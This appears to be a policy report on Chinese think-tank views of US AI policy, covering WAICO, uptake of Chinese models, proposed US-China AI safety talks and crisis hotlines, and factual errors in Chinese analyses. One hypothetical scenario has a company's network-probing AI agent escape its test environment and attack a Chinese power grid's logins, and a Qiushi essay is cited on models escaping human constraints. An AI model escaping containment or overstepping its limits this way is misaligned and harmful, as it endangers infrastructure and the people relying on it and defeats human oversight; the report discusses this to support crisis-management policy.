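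Eight more countries signed at the end of July. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. On 9 November Xinhua reported 38 founding members and said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, put the number at about 50, according to the Syrian news agency SANA. He may have been counting countries that had only expressed interest, and the official number is safer to use.

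The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* noted in October that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. None of the eight later signatories is in either group. Several members, such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, are under American sanctions and had little chance of an American package anyway. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam are more significant recruits. Vietnam regards China as a military threat, as Lee notes, so its signature probably shows that joining has few drawbacks, not that Hanoi has taken a side.

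The organization also complicates the advice to work through the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. The agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is an independent body headquartered in Shanghai. Beijing will find it easier to lead than the UN, where Lu and Cai complain that American policy has turned every forum into a battlefield. But WAICO's decisions will carry little weight with the countries that stayed out.

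WAICO's planned work is still rather vague. Anadolu's *What to expect from China’s global AI conference* mentions a platform for matching supply with demand, which sounds like a way to find customers for Chinese companies, much as American diplomats now offer approved packages from a menu. The Russian site Klerk lists joint research, education projects and help with bringing AI into industry and medicine. At the first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian diplomat asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). China can easily supply models, but computing power would be harder because Chinese developers don't have enough themselves.

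### How widely do foreigners use Chinese models?

Developers abroad have adopted Chinese models much faster than governments have joined the organization. Hugging Face reported in August 2026 that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Another Global Times article, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), gave the 3 billion as a cumulative total, in which case the comparison with Google and Meta is unfair. Downloads are also a rough measure, since one company's servers may fetch the same model many times.

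South Korea provides better evidence, partly because it is an American ally and an early member of Pax Silica. The Korean think tank Rockbridge Network looked at 1,845 models that developers in the country published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American models and 14.9 percent on Korean ones (The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026)). The Chinese share was 1.2 percent in 2023. Many of the published models are probably small experiments, and the counts do not show what Korean banks or ministries use.

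Paid use has also shifted toward Chinese models. In the second week of October 2026, they received about 48 percent of requests on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 percent (The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026)). These figures exclude large companies that buy directly from one American supplier, so OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most.

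This is roughly the "price revolution" Di wanted, although companies seem to have brought it about without diplomatic pressure. It is less clear whether it brings in much money. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026), an investor said that Chinese models might take future revenue from American ones. But at DeepSeek's prices, a Chinese company needs many times as many requests to earn as much as an American competitor.

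### Two offers to one government

Lee divides Southeast Asian countries by how much control they have over their own AI policy. Singapore can choose its suppliers. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste have few options and tend to take whatever standards come with the technology. The main contest is over the six in between, which are Thailand, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia and Brunei.

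If the Indonesian government wanted an AI assistant for its public clinics, an American consortium could sell it everything from chips to a finished medical application. A Chinese supplier could offer a model to download or a service on a Chinese cloud. These are quite different, but discussions of "Chinese AI" often don't distinguish between them.

| | American package | Chinese model on Indonesian machines | Chinese model on a Chinese cloud |
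|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Highest, perhaps with American loans | Free model, but Indonesia pays for machines and staff | Low fees for each use |
| Who can cut it off | Washington or the supplier | Nobody, once Indonesia has the model | Beijing or the supplier |
| Main security worry | Data held by American companies | Hidden flaws and censored answers | Data reaching China |
| Cost of leaving | High, above all for chips and data centers | Low for the model, high for the machines | Rises as more services use the cloud |

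Chinese models are cheaper, but by less than their advertised rates imply. DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents for a million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Rockbridge researchers found that Chinese models' output cost about one-34th as much as that of comparable top models, but that running a full set of test questions cost about a quarter as much, probably because the cheaper models write more text to reach an answer. That saving still matters to a health ministry, and American companies have started cutting prices as well.

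Running an open model on Indonesia's own machines gives the government the most control, because nobody can withdraw the model. Anthropic's foreign customers, by contrast, lost access to its newest models overnight in June 2026. The difficulty is getting the machines. The November chip rule covers Indonesia but largely exempts American companies, so an Indonesian agency may find it easier to rent chips from an American cloud company than to buy its own. Renting would take away part of the independence that an open model offers.

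Security concerns, however, count against using Chinese models. In a survey of 102 small and medium-sized Korean companies published alongside Rockbridge's report, 80.2 percent feared that Chinese models might leak data and 67.7 percent complained that the handling of personal data was opaque. Running a model locally addresses most of the worry about leaks, but it does not remove the political training that Chinese regulators require, which makes models refuse questions about subjects like Tiananmen Square. Such refusals would matter a good deal in a school, though little in a clinic.

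Korean developers based 79.5 percent of their new models on American ones in 2023, so their move to Chinese models took about three years, and they could presumably move back. But they were choosing a model for each new project, and a ministry that uses one large system every day would find switching harder. It is also harder to leave a Chinese cloud than a Chinese model. Lee's example is INDONET, an Indonesian technology company that resells Alibaba Cloud and builds it into its own products, so its growth depends on Alibaba's.

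The government could also combine the offers, or use an American open model such as Google's Gemma, which was the base for 14.7 percent of the new Korean models. Indonesia has good reason to keep both sides interested. It was a founding member of WAICO, and between 2017 and 2022 it received about $7.2 billion in Chinese digital loans and investment, more than any other country on Lee's list.

### Does the Chinese offer create dependence too?

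Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo warn that the American stack makes its customers dependent, and American critics say the same of China. Lee argues that Beijing wants to be everywhere first with products that are "good enough", even at a loss, and to use the resulting dependence to set standards. China bundles these products with loans, power grids, data centers and training. Some governments also buy Chinese surveillance systems, which are particularly hard to replace. Google, which sells competing models and cloud services, sponsored Lee's memo. Lee's figures for 2010 to 2021 do not show a large Chinese lead. American investors made 185 AI deals in the region worth $2.1 billion, and Chinese investors made 50 worth $2.5 billion.

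Lee infers Chinese intentions mostly from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. Di's essay is more direct evidence, because Di is an adviser and recommends what Lee fears, namely diplomatic pressure, sales below cost and control of the markets in between. However, Di speaks for himself and not for the government.

Chinese officials answer that they are sharing a public good. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South and let every country share the benefits of AI. Lu and Cai contrast an open, inclusive Chinese approach with a closed American one. Analysts quoted by Global Times say foreign developers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, flexible and easy to adapt. Cai Cuihong's idea of China as an extra supplier is probably the best reply, because a country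 with two suppliers depends less on either.

The Chinese reply is convincing for downloaded models, but it does not cover cloud services, data centers or surveillance systems, where a Chinese supplier has as much power over a customer as an American one. Lee also thinks warnings about entrapment will not persuade poorer governments, which fear missing out on AI more than depending on China.

Users of an open model still depend on its developer, because they will want the next version. In September 2025, Di could assume that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best work. If the draft export controls take effect, foreign users will also depend on Beijing to keep its promise to automatically license open-source releases.

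## Do they advise talking to Washington about the dangers of AI?

Most Chinese analysts who write about AI risk want Beijing to talk to Washington about accidents and misuse, but hardly any want the two governments to slow the technology down together. The most detailed proposals are in the June 2026 CISS report by Xiao and colleagues, which draws on 14 rounds of Track 2 talks with the Brookings Institution. It was published a few weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Four of its five essays propose things for the two sides to do, and the fifth, by Lu Chuanying, compares two roads to AGI.

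### When a failure looks like an attack

Xiao Qian worries most that a government will mistake an AI failure for a hostile act. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to inspect, officials will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack. That doubt could be dangerous in a crisis. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University made nearly the same point in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

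Xiao cites two dangers from the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI helps cyberattackers find software flaws faster, and it may let a small group do biological harm that once required a state laboratory. Xiao proposes more expert talks about advanced models, better channels for reporting major incidents, joint discussions on how to test models, and confidence-building measures (small steps that make each side's behavior more predictable) for military AI and cyber operations.

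The diagnosis is convincing, but Xiao asks only Washington to change its attitude and stop treating China exclusively as a rival. Xiao doesn't say what Beijing should disclose about its own AI systems or accidents, which is probably the first thing an American official would ask.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Xi and Biden stated that humans must control nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao wants China and the United States to take this principle to the United Nations and to persuade other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt it.

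Sun would also extend the principle to some non-nuclear weapons. The Chinese text by 肖 and colleagues specifies conventional strategic weapons with deterrent force and enormous destructive power, while the English text mentions only "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential". Sun leaves the definition to Track 2 talks. If the definition covered long-range conventional missiles, the principle would restrict China's own forces too, and Sun does not discuss whether the Chinese military would accept that.

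Sun considers it unrealistic to ban AI completely from nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and give orders. Sun also thinks AI may do some good there. Sun proposes instead that experts divide nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps, look for what could go wrong at each, and agree on red lines.

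The 2024 principle is not enough because AI can influence a decision to fire even when humans make it. A program that searches satellite images for missile launches, for example, would affect what they believed was happening. Qi Haotian makes this point in the military chapter, writing that the problem goes beyond who controls the button because AI will be used at many points in a large system of people and machines.

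Sun's method is sensible, but each side would have to describe parts of its nuclear command system to the other. Sun admits that secrecy, mistrust and difficult verification make this unlikely soon, and advises both governments to promote the existing principle before attempting deeper military talks. For now Sun suggests discussing civilian subjects, such as a common way to grade risks, AI's effect on jobs, and its use in forecasting disasters and epidemics. These are easier topics, but officials could discuss them for several meetings without reaching the dangerous questions.

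### A hotline that only checks facts

Qi's proposal is the most precise in the report. It models a new channel on the American-Soviet hotline, but its users would only "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not try to solve the crisis. "Degraded" means that a system is working badly, and "spoofed" that somebody has faked the signs. The two sides would agree in advance on a short list of facts to exchange quickly, and leave arguments about blame for later.

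Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weak points in computer networks. The agent gets out of its test environment and starts trying passwords on the control systems of a power company in Guangdong. At ten past two in the morning, Chinese engineers see thousands of login attempts from American addresses. The cause could be a malfunction, criminals renting American servers, or the opening of a military attack. Using Qi's list, the first exchange might look like this:

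| Fact on Qi's list | Beijing's message | Washington's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Began at 02:10 and continues | Agent left its test system at about 02:05, Beijing time |
| Affected sector | Electricity in one province | Electricity companies in China and two other countries |
| Confidence about the source | Low: American addresses, unknown operator | High: a private company's test agent |
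| Signs of faking | None found yet | None: the company's records match |
| Steps to contain it | Power company has cut its outside connections | Company shut the agent down at 03:20 |

Beijing could check this reply. If the attempts stop at 03:20 and the two other countries saw the same traffic, the explanation is probably true. If the attempts continue, the reply was wrong or incomplete. Chinese commanders would know more within about an hour and could hold off on retaliation until then.

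The channel would work much better for accidents than for deception, because a real attacker would send the same reassuring reply. Each side might leave parts of the list blank, since a full report reveals how much its monitoring can detect. In this example, Washington could answer only if the company had noticed the problem and told the government. The channel also fails if either side refuses to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said Beijing had declined a call between the two defense chiefs.

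Qi has fairly modest expectations for talks and warns that recognizing a shared risk will not by itself stop two mutually suspicious governments from provoking each other. Qi thinks they might one day share some of their methods for testing military AI. In the meantime, they could jointly support a minimal rule, through the UN or among the Security Council's five permanent members, that certain AI weapons may be used only under certain conditions. Qi thinks even an imprecise rule would be a start.

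### A few hours to check a video

Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, applies the hotline idea to fake videos and images. Dong notes that disinformation rarely comes up in US-China talks on AI, except as an accusation. But a fake can do damage before anyone establishes the truth. If a forged video showed an American destroyer ramming a Chinese coast guard ship, angry crowds and official protests might follow within hours, and each government would tend to assume the worst about the other.

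Dong writes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took almost 12 hours to receive and decode. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the next year and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong says the hotline gave leaders time to avoid irreversible decisions, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

Dong wants to add a rule to existing crisis channels so that the two governments have a few hours to consult before they respond politically to suspected AI fakes. They would also make their standards for labeling AI content compatible, so that each could read the labels the other's AI tools attach to a video. Each country would also publish more official records in machine-readable form, because people increasingly ask chatbots about subjects like Taiwan.

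A few hours may not be enough, since Dong also says professional analysis of a video takes days or weeks. The delay would mostly give one government time to ask the other a simple question, such as where its destroyer was that morning. Labels would help with honest mistakes, but a forger can remove them or use a tool that never adds them.

The third proposal is the most awkward because Dong also warns that future propaganda may target AI models instead of people, by filling the internet with text that later turns up in the models' answers. A government that publishes large amounts of official material for models to find would be doing something rather similar, and Americans would probably see Chinese efforts that way.

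### Four kinds of field

Lu and Cai Yue of Tongji University wrote before any of the 2026 summits, and were more pessimistic about governments. They suggested a different approach for each kind of field:

- In basic research, the two countries would keep competing but within limits.
- In research on AI risks, they would work together.
- In civilian uses, they would look for ways in which their strengths complement each other.
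- In security, they would concentrate on preventing and managing crises.

Lu and Cai don't think past nuclear arms agreements can simply be copied, because AI blurs the lines between military and civilian technology and between development and use. They want red lines for deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI-driven attacks. They also want common methods for evaluating safety and testing models, and a regular channel for emergencies modeled on the Cold War hotline.

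They set out the categories more clearly in their summary than in the article itself, where they say little about civilian uses. They put basic research under managed competition but then recommend joint research on generative AI and brain-inspired computing as an academic bridge between the two countries. Both fields are among those in which the countries compete hardest.

Lu and Cai expected cooperation between governments to be extremely hard to achieve (极难达成), so they looked to universities and companies to maintain contact. They noted that Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft's research laboratory continued to work together during Trump's first term. Such work may be harder now, because they also report that international collaboration in American AI research has fallen markedly.

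Lu and Cai underestimated how willing Trump and Xi were to talk, since the two leaders agreed to a government dialogue seven months later. But agreeing to hold talks is much easier than agreeing on the red lines Lu and Cai had in mind.

### Do American warnings aim to slow China?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down to gain time to manage the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In the same essay Amodei urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centers abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

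Chinese state newspapers attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development within days. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global rule-making, Chen reported for Reuters in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. China Daily said Anthropic wanted to blunt China's advance, win favorable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But China Daily supported the planned safety dialogue between the American and Chinese governments in the same piece, which Tom's Hardware quotes at length in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

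The foreign ministry was milder. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun agreed that safeguards are needed to keep AI from getting out of control. He added that no country or company could find the answers alone, and that the UN should be the main forum. The day before, Chinese authorities had published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated list of risks.

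These suspicions predate Amodei's essay. In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic published a paper on American and Chinese leadership in AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described it as a call for measures to slow China's AI development. The Fudan team did not advise Beijing to refuse safety talks. It proposed judging both sides' sincerity by what they did about advanced chips, the issue it considered easiest to check.

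The chip test is weaker evidence of American motives than the team suggests, because it was mainly Beijing that kept out the H200 chips Washington had approved. The team blamed the American conditions on the sales, which had raised Chinese fears of tampering.

The skeptics have one strong argument, which is that Amodei asked for both a slower American industry and less computing power for China, and the second would hold China back whether or not the first happened. The two requests fit together for Amodei, who told CBS that his toughest dilemma was that China might not slow down. Tighter chip controls would let American companies slow down without losing their lead. That may be reasonable for an American company, but it gives Beijing little reason to slow down too.

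Some evidence suggests that Amodei and Altman are not only trying to hurt Chinese competitors. Both said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei's proposals would also legally bind American laboratories, even though he could have asked for the chip controls alone.

The slowdown is not Washington's policy, though skeptics may think it is. Trump dismissed the warnings the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Prominent Chinese scientists agree with him on this. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls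 From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who moderated the session, pointed out that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross its limits, so regulators might learn which systems to restrict only after something had gone wrong. Amodei gives a similar reason for wanting a slower pace.

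Some people in each country also suspect the other of using safety talks to gain time. The Fudan team reported that hawkish researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations think China wants dialogue in order to delay technological decoupling and catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. None of these explanations rules out a real interest in avoiding accidents.

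### The Party's journal on losing control

The strongest warning from an official Chinese source appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束), and that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and even threaten human survival, during an "intelligence explosion", in which its capabilities grow at a rapidly increasing rate.

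jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collected reactions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of progress. Others may take the essay as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy.

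The warning takes up only one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan spends more time on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for export controls and closed clubs that hinder cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

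Qing Yuan therefore shares both Xiao's fear of AI and the newspapers' resentment of Washington. The essay treats loss of control as a reason for more international cooperation, and American policy as the main obstacle to that cooperation. It does not propose slowing AI development. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing the kind of AI that worries Amodei most. The AI developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, "a very plain idea".

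### What the two governments have agreed

Xi and Biden agreed to official talks on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, but officials met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. The second round never took place after Trump returned to office. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. China's foreign ministry confirmed this four days after Trump left, the South China Morning Post reported.

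Before the summit, American newspapers reported that officials were considering three topics: failures of advanced models, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and attacks by criminals or terrorists using open models. Bessent then narrowed the list to the last of these. He wanted a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

The Fudan team welcomed this as a threat that both countries could agree on. But a strict rule against letting criminals obtain powerful models would restrict Chinese companies far more than American ones, because the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are not. It would also conflict with the advice of Lu and Cai, among others, to spread open models abroad. The Fudan team does not mention these problems.

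The September summit in Washington produced the result closest to the think tanks' advice. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, to hold a dialogue on AI by November, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xiao had asked for an incident channel and Qi for crisis communication. Trump also said he did not want to open up American AI to China, so Qi's idea of sharing test methods seems unlikely to be adopted soon.

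In November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. That would go further than Sun's proposal, because it would cover all military decisions, not only those about nuclear and other strategic weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and China's record of the meeting is short. The 2024 principle on nuclear weapons is firmer, since both governments published it.

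By early December it was unclear whether the incident channel was working. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have met about it in Shenzhen. The Fudan team had noted in May that trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks because they already met often. This makes meetings easier to arrange, but a hotline like Qi's needs military and cybersecurity officers who can answer at any hour.

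Gong said in Hong Kong that the two sides should first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. In the Guangdong example, the company might record a test that went wrong but did no damage, while the Chinese engineers would report an attempted attack on the power grid. Without a common definition, Washington might have no duty to say anything until Beijing asked.

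## How accurate and how influential are these assessments?

Chinese analysts mostly cite sources for their claims about American policy, and many of these are public government pages or law firm summaries. Most of the factual claims are accurate. The errors range from two swapped digits to a quotation that Vice President Vance does not seem to have said. A few of these errors support conclusions that look weaker without them.

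It is much harder to find out whether officials in Beijing act on the analysis. Some institutes name the ministries that commission their work, but the ministries rarely say what they do with it.

### Mistakes that hardly matter

Li and Fan of CICIR wrote in China-US Focus that Washington had published 10,086 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, counted 10,068, the figure that Cai and Wang of Fudan use. The White House (2025) said only that there were more than 10,000. Somebody probably swapped two digits, and the difference doesn't affect the rest of Li and Fan's article.

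Xiao of CISS mistakenly calls Michael Kratsios the CEO of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Alexandr Wang ran the company when Trump chose Kratsios for the White House. Cai and Wang Yibo call Kratsios a former general manager in one passage and, correctly, a former managing director and head of strategy in another. Xiao's error does little to weaken the point that technology executives moved into government, since Kratsios was a senior executive at the company. The more important problem is that Kratsios had already worked on technology policy in Trump's first administration, which makes him a weaker example of the tech right's arrival in Washington.

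Lu and Cai of Tongji University say Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on his first day back in office, but he took office on 20 January 2025 and signed it on the 23rd. They may have merged it with a first-day order that revoked dozens of Biden's orders, including his 2023 AI order. They also write that Order 14179 told agencies to set up sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. Xiao correctly attributes the sandboxes to the July Plan. The January order mainly started a review of Biden's policies and commissioned the Plan.

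Lu counts four executive orders in July 2025 by mistakenly including the Plan. According to *AI in every home*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the three actual orders bind federal agencies and the Plan does not. Lu's count therefore makes Washington's program look slightly more settled than it was.

### Mistakes that support an argument

Lu and Cai see an economic nationalist logic in Trump's AI policy, and their first example is government purchasing. They write that in February 2024 the Trump administration tightened the Buy American Act, which makes federal agencies favor domestic goods. They say it required at least 75 percent domestic content in AI software and specialized chips and had the White House budget office audit agencies every quarter.

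Biden was president in February 2024. Their footnote leads to Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Issues Final DFARS Rule Implementing Increased Buy American Restrictions* (2024), a law firm's summary of a Defense Department rule. The rule carried out an order Biden signed in January 2021, as Blank Rome's *DOD Finalizes Rule Concerning Domestic Content Preference* confirms. It requires American components to make up 65 percent of a product's component costs from 2024 through 2028 and 75 percent from 2029. The threshold drops to 55 percent if domestic goods are unavailable or unreasonably expensive. The summary does not mention AI software, AI chips or quarterly audits.

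Lu and Cai's other example is a March 2025 change to the conditions for chip subsidies. They cite an article on it by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whose title begins "The CHIPS Act Already Puts America First". Biden signed that act in 2022. Much of their evidence for the nationalist logic describes his policy, not Trump's. They may still be right about that logic, since Trump's tariffs show that he wants production at home.

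The 2025 Pentagon plan that Chinese analysts say made generative language models a core part of rapid decision-making was actually announced in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the Pentagon adopted such a plan later, they do not cite it.

Lu and Cai describe American policy as moving from technical controls to a total blockade. As one of their main examples, they say, without citing a source, that the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for cloud computing, model weights and advanced algorithms in March 2025. The rule that covered model weights was Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump's officials said in May they would rescind. The department did not publish its licensing rule on rented computing power until November 2026. Lu and Cai were right about the direction of American policy on cloud computing, but they described the controls as already in place.

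Lu and Cai also make two shaky claims about the wider effects of the competition. They write that nearly 40 percent of American AI research in 2023 involved international collaboration, and that the share has fallen markedly in the past two years. The government report they cite came out in 2024, so it cannot show a two-year fall after 2023. They also say that talks on lethal autonomous weapons formally stopped in 2024 because the main powers disagreed, but the UN's expert group on these weapons met in both 2024 and 2025.

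Lu and Cai list Mike Waltz among the representatives of the tech right who wrote the Plan. Waltz, a former army officer and congressman, became Trump's national security adviser, and as Cai and Wang note, the January order gave whoever held that office a share in drafting the Plan. He therefore had a role because of his office, and he lost the post in May 2025, before the Plan came out. Including him makes the tech right look more dominant than it was.

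### The sentence Vance does not seem to have said

According to Lu and Cai, Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "algorithm barriers are the last dam of the free world" (算法壁垒就是自由世界的最后堤坝). They cite this to show that the administration ties deregulation to deterring China.

Neither the sentence nor anything like it appears in the main body of the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance made four points, on American leadership, regulation, ideological bias and workers, and closed with an anecdote about France. In the same article, Lu and Cai accurately paraphrase his remark that the AI future will not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the footnotes for both passages lead to the same web page. They probably took the sentence about the dam from a secondary account and attached the official link.

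Their argument holds without it. Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". He warned that buying subsidized technology from authoritarian regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China in that passage, but he almost certainly meant it, since he mentioned cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

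The invented line changes the tone because its image of a dam is defensive, while Vance's first point was that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and that the United States would be other countries' "partner of choice". Cai and Wang quote this passage correctly, and it was a much better clue than the invented line to the export program that Trump ordered five months later.

### AGI in 2016

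In 肖 and colleagues, Lu writes that Washington began planning systematically for AGI under Obama, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). But in that report the council called general AI "notional" and said "a broad chasm" separated it from the AI of the time (reprinted in Robotics Law Journal, 2016). The council also said that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had "made little headway".

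The council did recommend research on longer-term capabilities and on how to manage the challenges they would bring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that worries about the dangers of AGI, welcomed this in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The recommendation is probably the best support Lu could find, but it is only advice to monitor AGI. Cai and Wang describe the same report as an effort to study and assess a new technology, and don't mention AGI.

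The most serious mistake in Lu's chapter is the claim that Washington already had AGI as a goal in 2016. Lu contrasts two national roads to AGI, each the product of a state's long-term choices. If Washington had no such goal in 2016, the American road looks more like one that companies started and the government joined late.

Most of the important mistakes in these assessments make American policy look more deliberate and hostile than the documents show, and make Trump's second-term policy look like more of a break with earlier policy than it is. A reader in Beijing who relied on these assessments would expect too much to change when Trump leaves office.

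### What they get right

Xiao's summary of the Plan is mostly reliable. It correctly describes a "try first" culture for industry and the plan to turn military colleges into centers of AI research. It also covers a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and arrangements to give the Pentagon access to commercial computing power in a major conflict. Xiao's account of private investment is less careful. Apple pledged another $100 billion in August 2025 for American suppliers, components and other projects, but contrary to Xiao's account, it did not agree to move key iPhone production lines to Texas.

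Forecasts are a harder test of accuracy than summaries, and Li and Fan made several before the Plan appeared. They were wrong about immigration but right about Washington's two main aims abroad. One was to spread American AI quickly. They quoted a RAND researcher who thought dominance in an industry usually comes from large-scale adoption and seldom from a laboratory breakthrough, and they cited the chip and data center agreements with Gulf states as a sign that the US government agreed. Trump ordered the export program seven weeks later.

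The other was to "optimize" the containment of China. American companies had complained that chip controls cost them foreign markets and sped up Chinese self-reliance. Jensen Huang of Nvidia warned that if Huawei's chips became good enough for training, China might replace American technology around the world. Li and Fan therefore expected Washington to try to balance holding China back with keeping a share of its market. The decisions to let Nvidia sell the H20 and later the H200 fit this expectation well, and they contradict the forecast of ever tighter controls CICIR had published in Chinese less than three weeks earlier.

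### Who advises and who drafts

CISS is the most open about its clients, which include the foreign ministry. In the closing note to 肖 and colleagues, the center adds that its studies of AI governance in other countries and regions contribute to policymaking, but it does not list the commissioned studies or say what the ministries did with them. Officials who commission a study want an answer, and they usually choose the question.

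CICIR, as part of the Ministry of State Security, has the most direct known channel to the leadership. But Shambaugh's description of its main customer is more than 20 years old and covers the institute as a whole. No public document seems to link a particular CICIR study of American AI policy to a decision.

CAICT's influence is the best documented, because it says it has led the support work on more than a hundred ministry documents. But those documents mostly concern China's own industry, and CAICT writes little about American intentions.

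The same is true of the individuals whose role is on record. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar, helped draft the AI Plus plan, a domestic program. The legal scholars who wrote an unofficial proposal on AI exports in 2026 were working on Chinese law. The Politburo invited engineers to lecture at its study sessions on AI, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025.

The people known to have shaped AI policy are mostly lawyers and engineers. Specialists on America have written most of the assessments, but there is little evidence that they influenced policy. Secrecy may partly explain this, since a ministry can publicly thank a lawyer for help with a published rule but is unlikely to reveal who advised it before a summit.

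In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers: real-world problems, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a public "world of ideas", and the bureaucracies that write the rules. Scholars, journalists and companies argue in the world of ideas, and proposals can move back and forth between the layers. If Sheehan is right, think tanks matter most after the leadership has decided that something needs a policy and before officials have settled the details. But he studied rules for algorithms and generated content, and decisions about Washington probably involve fewer people and less public debate.

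### Did the advice come before the policy?

Publication dates can rule out influence more easily than prove it. Advice published after a decision cannot have caused it, unless the author gave the same advice earlier in private.

| Advice | When it appeared | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Cai: build on Chinese technology and open models | October 2025 | National AI fund, January 2025; Xi's instructions on self-reliance, April 2025 |
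| Huang Ping: make the state a customer for AI | September 2025 | AI Plus plan, August 2025 |
| Huang Ping: stay "unilaterally open" | September 2025 | Draft controls on AI exports, October 2026 |
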